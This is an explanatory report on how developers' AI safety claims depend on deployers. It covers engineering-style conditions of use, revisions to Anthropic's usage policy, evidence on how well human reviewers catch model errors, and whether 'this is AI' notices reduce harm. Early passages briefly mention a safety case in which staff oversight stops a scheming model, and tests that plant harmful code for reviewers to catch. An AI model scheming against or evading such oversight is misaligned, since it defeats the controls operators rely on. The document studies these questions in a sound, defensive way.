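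This was a role-play with one safety case and an invented firm. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both the review and the trial, so the trial isn't an independent check on the review. DeepMind had never offered its case to customers. Still, any buyer of the model would face the problem of the missing controls. Barrett and colleagues note that a true inability case would transfer to customers, but they expect such cases to stop working for the most capable models. They know of no case that shows a model is safe everywhere because its aims are sound. They want developers to state the conditions under which a safety claim holds, as suppliers of railway and car parts do. Without that, customers have to build their own control arguments, and a clinic is much worse placed to do this than a team with safety engineers and 12 weeks.

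### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can record the dependencies in a table, working backwards from the developer's conclusion. A typical conclusion is OpenAI's statement in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

1. List everything the conclusion needs a deployer to do. Look for "can", "may", "should" and "in some contexts", and for unexplained settings such as "production" or "internal deployment". For each test result, ask what surrounded the model during the test and whether a deployer will have the same.
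2. Strike out each dependency in turn, and record whether the risk, the scope or only the blame changes. Where the role is unclear, write that down and ask the developer.
3. Name who must act. "Enterprises" is too vague if the person who has to do the work is the only nurse on a night shift.
4. Record the evidence that they do act. A rule in the usage policy doesn't count, and neither does a trial showing that the safeguard works when somebody uses it.

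| Dependency | Role | Who must act | Evidence that they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse reads the chatbot's medical advice | Risk reduction | Each clinic | None; the trial tested only nurses who were reading |
| Deployers filter gpt-oss's reasoning before showing it (OpenAI) | Limit on scope | Anyone who builds a product on the model | Hard to get, because OpenAI can't see downloaded copies in use |
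| API customers attach an identifier for each end user of GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Unclear: optional, but part of a set counted as risk reduction | Customers whose products serve many people | No figure given; OpenAI could count it in its own traffic |
| Staff oversight stops a scheming model (Barrett and colleagues) | Risk reduction, presented as the model's inability | Google, or RobotCorp if it reuses the case | For Google, a comparison with human employees; for RobotCorp, none yet |

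## Writing a requirement that can be checked

Reviewers often leave the evidence column of their table empty because the requirement doesn't specify what to look for. If a developer writes only that clinics must "ensure human review", a manager and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether a nurse meets the requirement by skimming the week's replies on Friday, after patients have read them.

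Manufacturers of sensors, car chips and railway equipment have a similar problem, because they don't control the machines their parts go into and a sound part can become dangerous if installed badly. Engineering standards have long required these manufacturers to write down the conditions on which their safety claims depend.

### How engineers pass on a condition

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts off a boiler when the pressure gets too high. A company that claims its part meets the standard (a "compliant item") must supply a *safety manual* with it. The manual identifies the exact version of the part, describes how it can fail and how often, and sets limits on its use, including any tests the owner must carry out. The *integrator*, the firm that builds the part into the boiler's safety system, must show that its design and maintenance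 plan stay within those limits.

Suppose a pressure sensor develops a hidden fault about once in every million hours of use, and the manual's figures assume that staff test it once a year. On average, a fault will have been there for half a year when they find it. The chance that the sensor is broken when the boiler needs it is roughly the fault rate times half the time between tests: 0.000001 × 8,760 hours ÷ 2, or about 1 in 230. If the owner tests it only every three years, the chance rises to about 1 in 76. For equipment that rarely has to act, the standard's second-lowest safety level allows fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands, so a single sensor no longer meets that level. The integrator has to fit a second sensor, find a better one or accept a lower level.

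A chip maker often designs a chip before any carmaker has chosen it, so the chip maker can't know what the chip will control. Under ISO 26262, which covers electronics in road vehicles, it can develop the chip as a *safety element out of context*, which means guessing what the future system will be like and recording the guesses as *assumptions of use*. The chip maker might assume, for example, that a separate component will monitor the chip's power supply. The firm that builds the chip into a brake controller has to check each assumption against its design. If the controller has no such component, the firm must work out whether the brakes are still safe enough. If they aren't, somebody has to change the controller or the chip.

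On European railways, EN 50129 requires the supplier of an electronic signalling system to write a safety case. The case must list its *safety-related application conditions*, which are the rules other people have to follow for its conclusion to hold. For example, some equipment counts axles to detect whether a stretch of track is empty. Its maker might require that after anyone resets the counter, someone confirms the track is clear before trains run at full speed.

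For each condition, the firm installing the signals can show that it has met the condition, perhaps by programming the signals to hold trains until someone confirms. Or it can use its own safety case to pass the condition on to the next party, such as the company running the trains. If it does neither, an assessor can see the gap and refuse to accept the case.

This last model fits the clinic well when a software firm has built the chatbot. The firm can program a queue that holds medication advice, but only the clinic can put a nurse in charge of it. Under the railway rule, the firm would have to list the nurse as a condition it was passing on to the clinic, and the clinic would have to respond to that condition.

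### What a usage policy leaves out

A clinic accepts a usage policy as a whole, without confirming that it meets each condition. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms made the policy part of the contract and let Anthropic update it. A clinic can agree to terms like these without anyone reading the section on medical advice, so its agreement is poor evidence that it has assigned a reviewer. The same terms made the customer responsible for judging "where human review is appropriate". A manager who read only the terms might think review was optional, although the policy requires it for medical advice.

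Evidence goes back to the developer only if the developer asks for it. Anthropic's terms for customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft require them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about whether they comply with the policy. Anthropic could make such a request, but the terms don't require a clinic to keep any particular record, so the clinic may have nothing to send. Anthropic also invites users to report inaccurate or harmful output. Those reports could reveal the model's mistakes, but a clinic is unlikely to report that it has no nurse.

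Under the engineering standards, the integrator doesn't usually send evidence back to the part's maker either. It keeps the evidence in its own safety documents, where an assessor can examine it. The sensor's maker can accept this because it claims only that the sensor will perform as described within the stated limits. A developer that counts on nurses to reduce risk is making a claim about the clinics themselves, so it needs their evidence, and most clinics have no safety case for an assessor to read.

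Anthropic can penalise a customer for breaching its policy, but the policy doesn't link a breach to any claim about how safe the model is. In the boiler example, by contrast, anyone can calculate how a missed test affects the safety claim.

A safety manual also covers one version of one part. Anthropic's policy covers all its products, so it can't easily include a warning that a particular model is weak on a particular group of drugs. A safety case for the model alone could include one. Barrett and colleagues, who ran the RobotCorp trial, conclude that customers would benefit from such component safety cases, but that the developers of the most advanced models don't make them available.

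### Three versions of Anthropic's rule

Better wording would help even without the rest of the engineering system. Anthropic has rewritten its rule on high-risk uses twice since 2024, and not every change made it easier to check.

Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced that organizations would have to take extra safety measures in high-risk uses from 6 June 2024. The policy that took effect that day listed seven areas, including healthcare, insurance and journalism. In each, "a qualified professional in that field" had to review advice or a decision "prior to dissemination or finalization". The rule covered content for consumers or the public, and decisions about an individual.

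An inspector could at least ask for the professional's name. But Anthropic didn't define "qualified", so a clinic couldn't be sure whether a pharmacist could review a diagnosis. The areas were also loosely defined. Healthcare included any use "affecting healthcare decisions" or patient care, which might cover software that plans nurses' shifts.

The second version took effect on 15 September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the high-risk requirements applied only when the model's output was "consumer-facing", not in dealings between businesses. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, but for some affected people it looks more like a reduction in protection, because the 2024 rule had covered decisions about an individual regardless of who saw the output.

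A landlord might use a model to rank applicants, read the ranking, and send the rejected applicants a short letter. In 2024 the landlord needed a qualified reviewer. On a plain reading of the 2025 announcement, he probably no longer did because the ranking went to a business, though one could argue that the letter was consumer-facing.

This narrower scope made one kind of check easier, because anyone can ask a public chatbot about a medicine and see its answer. But the rule no longer covered many of the decisions that are hardest to see from outside. The change also created new disputes, such as whether an answer becomes consumer-facing when a receptionist pastes it into an email to a patient.

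The third version takes effect on 12 November 2026. It was announced on 8 October, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic prohíbe tratar con crueldad a Claude* (2026). In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), the company again describes the changes to the requirements for areas like health and finance as clarifications, but several of the changes alter who has to do what.

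The main change is that the rule now applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's models to make a recommendation in one of eleven areas, most of which Anthropic defines by listing acts. Housing, for instance, includes "approving, denying, or ranking a rental or purchase application". The landlord therefore needs a reviewer again. The acts are specific enough that the developer of a hosted model could search its traffic for them. The developer still couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the ranking, but it would know which customers to ask.

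Some of the eleven areas, such as public benefits and immigration status, weren't on the 2024 list. Journalism is no longer on the list, so this rule doesn't require an editor to read automated news articles before a newspaper publishes them.

The new policy also defines who counts as qualified. An inspector can look up a licence in a public register. Where the law requires no licence, training or experience is enough, so a landlord who has let flats for ten years could probably name himself as the qualified person.

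The reviewer's authority to change the recommendation is new since 2024 and fairly easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the software lets the nurse edit a reply. The requirement to review "meaningfully" is harder to check, because the policy doesn't define the word. The requirement rules out approving every reply unread, but an inspector would have trouble proving that a nurse had done so.

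The new policy also makes the qualified person responsible for accuracy, where the 2024 policy made the business responsible. An inspector can now look for a named person, but a nurse may also be blamed for errors she missed because her clinic gave her ten minutes to read forty replies.

An exclusion for internal drafting and analysis makes the rule harder to check. The rule covers ranking job applicants, but probably not summarising their applications if a person then decides. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could have much the same effect as a low rank, but someone checking the employer's records would see a human decision and no breach.

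The exemption for favourable decisions is fairly easy to check because it covers only four kinds of decision and depends on the outcome, which an insurer, for instance, has to record anyway. An inspector can pull out every refusal and partial payment and look for a reviewer's name on each. However, nobody may notice when the model makes a mistake in someone's favour. A person wrongly granted a benefit, for example, may be happy with the decision until the agency asks for the money back.

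The limits on physical equipment come closest to the engineering standards. A technician can test an infusion pump's dose limit in an afternoon by sending a command for too large a dose and seeing whether the pump rejects it. Finding out whether nurses read what they approve would take several months of observation.

### Rewriting "ensure human review"

A developer could turn the vague clause into a condition of use that somebody can check. The version below is for the clinic, and its numbers are only examples.

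1. This condition applies to every reply that recommends starting, stopping or changing a medicine for a particular patient.
2. Before the patient can see the reply, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist must read it together with the patient's question and current list of medicines. The clinic must have named this person in advance, and their licence must cover such advice.
3. The reviewer must be able to edit the reply, reject it or write a different one. The clinic's software must hold the reply until the reviewer decides. After two hours without a decision, it must show the patient the clinic's phone number.
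4. For one year, the clinic must keep the model's text, the text the patient received, the reviewer's name and the time of the decision. Every three months it must send the developer the number of replies this condition covered and the number that reached patients without review. It must also read 200 randomly chosen replies that the software did not hold, and report how many the software should have held.
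5. The developer's claim that the model is safe for medication advice covers only clinics that have accepted this condition in writing and sent their latest report. A clinic that cannot meet the condition must switch medication advice off and notify the developer.

The first two parts specify who acts and when. The nurse needs the list of medicines because she can't spot a dangerous combination from the reply alone. The third part gives her authority that the software enforces, so a busy clinic can't send the advice first and review it later. The phone number matters because holding a reply can also cause harm if the patient has a serious side effect.

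The random sample is needed because the software can only hold medication advice that it recognises. Suppose the clinic sends 2,000 replies in three months, and the software holds 100, all of which a nurse reviews. The clinic would report perfect compliance. But if the software missed another 25 replies containing medication advice, nurses reviewed only 100 out of 125, or 80 per cent. A sample of 200 from the 1,900 replies that the software let through would include two or three of the missed ones on average, and would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time.

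If 30 of 100 clinics send no report, the fifth part requires the developer to stop describing those 30 as covered, which a usage policy doesn't do. Under the vague clause, the developer would have no reason to treat them differently from the other 70.

Clinics could still send false figures. The developer of a hosted model can partly check these by estimating from its own traffic how often each clinic's chatbot discusses medicines. If a clinic reports 100 such replies and the developer estimates 400, the developer can ask why. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see this traffic, so it would depend on the clinic's honesty or an outside inspector. Even accurate records show only that a nurse approved each reply, not how many mistakes she catches.

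### The burden on small deployers

Conditions this detailed are hard for small organizations to meet. A practice with two doctors, unlike a hospital group, has no staff to write reports and argue with suppliers, so it might ignore the condition or give up the chatbot. Large competitors would then gain from a rule meant to protect patients. The developer might also be tempted to shift every awkward risk to the practice by adding another condition, until the list was too long for anyone there to read.

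Much of the work, though, is the review itself, which the vague clause already required. A nurse who spends three minutes on each of the 100 held replies spends five hours on them every three months. Good software can keep the records without extra effort from her. The detail can even save time, because the practice no longer has to guess what "ensure" means or pay a lawyer to interpret it.

Reading 200 replies at a minute each takes more than three hours, and 200 is far too many for a practice that sends only 300 in three months. The firm that supplies the software could divide the work among its customers. If it serves 50 small practices, each could read four replies, and the firm would still have 200 from which to judge how well its software recognises medication advice. The pooled figure could hide one practice that had set the software up badly, so the firm would need to check each practice's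 settings separately.

The developer can also do more of the work itself by supplying the queue, the records and the report as standard software, with medication advice switched off until a clinic names a reviewer. It could apply the full condition only to advice that can cause lasting harm, and require much less for a chatbot that explains opening hours.

Some practices will still have no one to review the advice. The condition excludes them, and the developer's claim shouldn't have included them. Some of their patients might be better off with unreviewed advice than with none. A developer that believes this can try to show it, but would need evidence about patients whose practices had no reviewer.

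## Judging whether human review prevents harm

Even if a nurse approves every reply, the safety argument still depends on the *effectiveness* of review, which is the share of harm that review prevents when a suitable person is actually reading. In the clinic's four-line argument, that share was nine in ten, an invented figure.

Policymakers have often assumed that human review is highly effective. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) concluded that regulators should rely on human monitors only in cases where someone has proved that they prevent harm. Researchers have since run trials with language models, which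 give more evidence about when review works.

### Five things that have to go right

Suppose the model tells a patient to stop a heart drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly. To protect her, the nurse must see the facts that make the advice wrong, have time to read it, recognise the mistake, have the authority to change the reply, and use that authority. If each of these goes right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the nurse stops about 59 per cent of such replies (0.9⁵). The failures probably happen together, since a rushed nurse also skips the patient's record, and that would raise the figure somewhat, though not above the success rate of the weakest step.

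If the software shows a nurse only the reply, she can't see the case, and the log will contain approvals for which nobody opened the patient's record. Hiring has the same problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, uses the example of a system that turns an applicant's recorded interview into a score from 0 to 100. A manager who looks only at the score can't tell whether it is unfair, and the log would have no record of anyone playing the recording.

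Lack of time is the easiest problem to detect in review records. A reply of 250 words takes about a minute to read, so a nurse who approves one after four seconds hasn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have been answering the phone.

It is harder to tell from records whether she can recognise a mistake. An override rate near zero is often taken as a sign of rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the model is rarely wrong, so interpreting it requires an estimate of the model's error rate. If 2 per cent of replies are dangerous and the nurse catches nine in ten of them, she should override about 1.8 per cent of replies. She reads 100 replies each quarter, and the chance of no overrides among them would be about one in six, so a quarter without overrides doesn't show that she is missing mistakes. In 500 replies, the chance of no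 overrides is about 1 in 9,000, so either she isn't catching mistakes or the model makes fewer than the developer thought.

If a nurse lacks the authority to override replies, the ones she rejects may still reach patients. An inspector can find this by comparing her version with the one the patient received. A nurse who has the authority may not use it, perhaps because overriding a reply takes a written explanation and approving it takes one click. Her override rate might then fall whenever the queue gets longer, or differ sharply from that of a colleague who reads similar replies.

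These traces can reveal that review has failed, but clean records don't show that it works. To test that, someone has to give reviewers known mistakes and count how many they catch, as the RobotCorp team planned to do with harmful code.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured one of the largest such effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80 per cent to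 20 per cent. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82 per cent to 45.5 per cent.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. The gap in ranking the right diagnosis first was 18 percentage points after adjustment.

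That gap is an average over all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. If the group given flawed advice did as well as the other on those three, the drop on the remaining three was roughly twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. A nurse reviewing the clinic's queue has to look at every reply, so she would be more exposed to errors than these physicians were.

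*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides data for estimating how often reviewers catch a model's errors. In the study, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the tool. But a safety argument that relies on review depends mostly on what happens when the model is wrong, and the published counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those 92, the physicians had the right answer beforehand, and they kept it in 31. In the 44 where they started with a wrong answer, none of them reached the right one. The final answer was therefore right about a third of the time when the tool was wrong, compared with about half before the physicians saw the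 tool's answer.

Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the tool's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, but they matter for the design of a review queue, because a deployer might well add sources to help the nurse check the reply. If the sources only look relevant, she may check less carefully. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a poor record too. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises several physician trials, reports one by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

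Multiple-choice tests understate what a real reviewer can do in one respect. A nurse who doesn't know the right answer can still stop a wrong one by holding the reply and asking a doctor. The physicians in the dermatology study had to choose an answer, so nobody knows how many of the 92 errors they would have referred to a colleague.

### Benefits, hiring and the combined record

Review can also introduce mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility. A control group of 31 worked unaided and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at one of ten levels from 53 to 100 per cent.

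On the questions that the control group found easiest, an incorrect suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. Caseworkers also often rejected good suggestions. Those whose chatbot was 96 to 100 per cent accurate got 76 per cent right, so they would have made far fewer mistakes by copying it. If a benefits office required these caseworkers to approve every answer from such a chatbot, their review could well make the advice applicants receive worse. However, the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools, whereas a real office would let them look up the rules. A developer that counts the errors reviewers remove should also count the errors they add.

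*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment-benefits agency. Staff used a model to draft follow-up questions about real past claims, and could edit, delete or add to its drafts. They rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the agency's historical records. But the system did not improve quality or speed compared with a control group who worked in the same test environment without it. The trial measured the usefulness of the drafts more than the catching of errors. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when a developer cites satisfied reviewers or a comparison with last year's records, both of which are easy to gather. The software also logged every edit and the seconds spent on each decision, which shows that a deployer can collect the traces described above.

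For hiring, the evidence supports the earlier worry that a reviewer who looks at one application at a time won't notice bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave AI recommendations to 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who were making hiring or lending decisions. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not it was biased. Their override rate would have looked healthy, but the overrides did not specifically correct the bias. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, cites another experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a race-biased AI selected the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without the AI, they had chosen the groups at equal rates.

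These results fit an older and much larger body of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, whose researchers did the work, combining the two tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI alone. Newer physician trials follow a similar pattern. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians diagnosed better with a model than with conventional resources, whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians with the model did not reliably beat the model alone.

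A developer making a safety argument needs a slightly different comparison, between the number of people hurt with review and the number hurt without it. Review could prevent the worst errors even if average scores fell, but few of these experiments separate dangerous mistakes from trivial ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether practice would help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the meta-analysis by arguing that people who can't learn during an experiment can't adapt how they work with the AI. This seems a fair criticism of a one-hour test. But The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Whether practice helps may depend on feedback, since a nurse who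 never hears what happened to her patients can't learn which of her approvals were mistakes.

### Lawyers who did not check

Lawyers met developers' requirements for a reviewer well before any usage policy mentioned one. They had a licence, relevant training, authority over the document and personal responsibility for it. Their check is also unusually easy, because anyone can look up a court case that a model invented and find that it doesn't exist.

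In 2023 a New York judge, P. Kevin Castel, penalised two lawyers who had filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers kept doing this after the case became famous. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. He filed two more documents with false citations after the court questioned the first, and the judge eventually entered judgment against his client. Each round of AI review may have made a personal check seem less necessary, and a clinic that has one model check another's replies should expect its nurse to react similarly.

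Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers have fewer invented cases to catch, and the fall isn't evidence that they check more carefully.

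The number of cases in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* can't show how often human review fails. The database includes a case mainly when a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It leaves out the much larger number of filings that people prepared with AI and that contained no invented material, or none that a judge noticed. To calculate how effective lawyers' checking is, one would need to know how many invented citations they removed before filing, and nobody records those. Suppose lawyers let 400 through. Their review would have been 90 per cent effective if they had caught 3,600 others, and 20 per cent effective if they had caught 100, but the database would be the same in both cases.

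Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most cases in it involve people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64 per cent of his British entries that way and 18 per cent as involving lawyers or their firms. He warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

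The record shows only that a licence and a duty to check don't guarantee that anyone checks, even when checking is easy. It also covers only the errors that are easiest to find. Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client. Looking up citations would not reveal these arguments, and a court might never remark on them.

### Speed and volume

A model can write far faster than anybody can read. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, drawing on a Guardian investigation, reports a complaint from Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, that a commercial AI produces 60 loosely connected pages where a lawyer using their own judgement will write three. The reader then has twenty times as much to check and probably no more time to do it.

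A nurse at the clinic who spends three minutes on each reply can review 20 an hour. If the chatbot drafts 200 an hour during a flu outbreak, the clinic can assign ten nurses, have one nurse spend 18 seconds on each reply, or let the queue grow until patients give up waiting. A clinic that bought the chatbot to save staff time won't hire nine more nurses, so 18-second reviews are the most likely outcome unless the software limits how many replies it releases per reviewer.

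Besides getting tired, reviewers may defer to the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check independently, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. A busy clinic is likely to give the review queue to a junior member of staff who has no time to look anything up.

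A better model may also make each remaining mistake harder to catch. A nurse who reads 100 replies a quarter will see, on average, two dangerous ones each quarter if the rate is one in 50, but only one every two and a half years if it is one in 1,000. By the time she sees one at the lower rate, she has good reason to trust the model. Most of the trials can't measure this effect, because the researchers planted errors in 30 to 50 per cent of cases.

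### Reviews in which people caught errors

A trial in which the model was rarely wrong gives a more hopeful result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes pathologists examining lung samples with and without a model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, the researchers judged that a pathologist had done harm by adopting the wrong prediction. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have misread some of those samples without being influenced by the model. But they were specialists examining the samples themselves, and they evidently didn't always accept the model's predictions.

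When a reviewer sees the AI's output seems to matter. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosing hormone disorders rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but they were more easily misled when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it. A clinic could therefore ask the nurse to record her advice before she sees the model's reply. This isn't enough by itself, since the dermatology physicians also answered first and still abandoned a third of their correct answers when given wrong advice.

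A warning about the particular case can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians each assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice, based on the average of three language models from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, and a developer could supply the same information itself. The ratings would probably help less when all the models make the same mistake, and a nurse could start accepting anything marked green without checking it.

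People have also caught errors outside laboratories. The Parliament Magazine mentions British child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and operators who stepped in when an autonomous car was getting into danger. These people could see the child's circumstances or the road directly, as the pathologists could see the tissue. A nurse who reads only a chatbot's summary of what a patient typed has much less information for catching errors.

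### What effectiveness an argument can claim

No trial has measured nurses reviewing a clinic chatbot, so any figure for the clinic involves judgement. The table gives ranges that seem defensible for four kinds of review.

| Kind of review | Effectiveness to claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can't see the facts, or approves in seconds | None | Nobody is checking the answer |
| Single decisions reviewed for bias in hiring or lending | None, unless a test shows otherwise | Professionals followed biased and unbiased advice equally often (Gaudeul and colleagues) |
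| A qualified person reads plausible advice with enough time, but nobody has tested them | About 20 to 45 per cent | Correct ratings by radiologists given wrong suggestions; about a third in the dermatology study |
| A reviewer who sees the original case and has passed a test with planted errors like the model's own | The low end of the test result, perhaps 80 per cent | The deployer's or developer's own test |

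The third row applies to most clinics that only follow a usage policy. Its range could be too low, because a nurse can refer a reply she is unsure about and the trial participants mostly couldn't. It could also be too high, because the participants had fewer distractions and knew that researchers would score their answers. A careful writer would use the bottom of the range until there was a local test.

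In the fourth row, the size of the test limits the claim. If nurses catch 45 of 50 planted errors, they catch 90 per cent, but with so small a test their true rate could plausibly be as low as about 78 per cent. At that rate, with a nurse reading the answers in every clinic, 22 of the model's 100 dangerous answers would reach patients, instead of the ten in the original argument. With untested nurses at the bottom of the third row's range, 80 would. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the model, since a nurse who is good at spotting the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

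## Judging whether telling users they are talking to AI reduces harm

If a clinic's only safeguard is a notice above the chat window that says "You are chatting with an AI assistant," the AI's replies stay the same. The notice protects a patient only if she sees it, learns something from it that she didn't know, and acts on that in a way that avoids the harm. A nurse who reviews replies, by contrast, can change them before the patient reads them.

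Deployers can give three kinds of notice. An *opening notice* appears when a session starts and may stay on the page. A *reminder* interrupts a conversation at intervals. A *decision notice* goes to someone when a business or public body has used a model to help make a decision about them. For example, a rejected tenant might receive one without ever having seen a chatbot.

A notice might reduce at least five harms, and each one requires the person to do something different.

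| Harm | What a person who knows "this is AI" should do differently |
|---|---|
| Deception about identity | Keep back secrets, money or sympathy they would give only to a human |
| Over-trust in advice | Check the advice with someone qualified before acting on it |
| Manipulation | Ask who wants to persuade them, and discount the argument |
| Emotional dependence | Hold back from attachment and keep up with friends and family |
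| Losing the chance to ask for a human | Ask for one |

### Two experiments from 2019

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied tightly scripted sales calls made by either a chatbot or a human to more than 6,200 potential customers, according to Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot*. Some customers learned at the start that the caller was a bot, and others learned later or not at all. Sales fell by more than 79.7 per cent when customers knew before buying, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Customers thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic when they had been told it was a bot. Luo and colleagues attributed this to prejudice, since the bot was competent.

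In the same year, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Everyone played at least 50 rounds with a person or a bot. The researchers told about half of the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Players cooperated more with bots they believed were human than with real humans. When they knew they faced a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points and the bots' advantage disappeared. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this had almost no effect.

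Both experiments show that a notice can change behaviour, but neither measured harm. A customer who hangs up on a bot may avoid a bad deal or miss a good one. In the game, players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so knowing the truth may have cost some of them money.

These effects are probably smaller now than they were in 2019. Luo and colleagues found a weaker reaction among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it since.

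### Who still needs telling

Most people who open a chat window now know they are talking to AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot about a policy issue. At least 98 per cent of those who saw no notice still said afterwards that they had been talking to AI. Nearly 30 per cent of this group also remembered seeing an AI label, although none had been shown to them.

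In other settings, people are less sure whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a survey of 503 UK adults, of whom 62.6 per cent had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About nine in ten of the experiences they described were commercial, mostly customer service. An opening notice adds most in these settings, and probably on the phone, where users can't tell from a chat window that they are talking to a machine.

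A notice does correct people's beliefs about whether AI is the source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for a policy. Without a label, 31 per cent thought AI had written it. When the researchers attributed the text to an expert AI model, 94.6 per cent believed them. But when they told another group that a human expert had written the same text, 89.3 per cent believed that too. People seem to trust such labels, so a dishonest deployer can deceive them with a false one.

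Training a model to say that it is AI whenever a user asks directly, as *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes, would not fully make up for a missing notice, because many users won't ask. *RealityTest* gave about 750 people in 49 countries an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to AI. Only 31 per cent of the replies put the question directly. Others asked, for instance, whether the other party was married, or suggested a video call.

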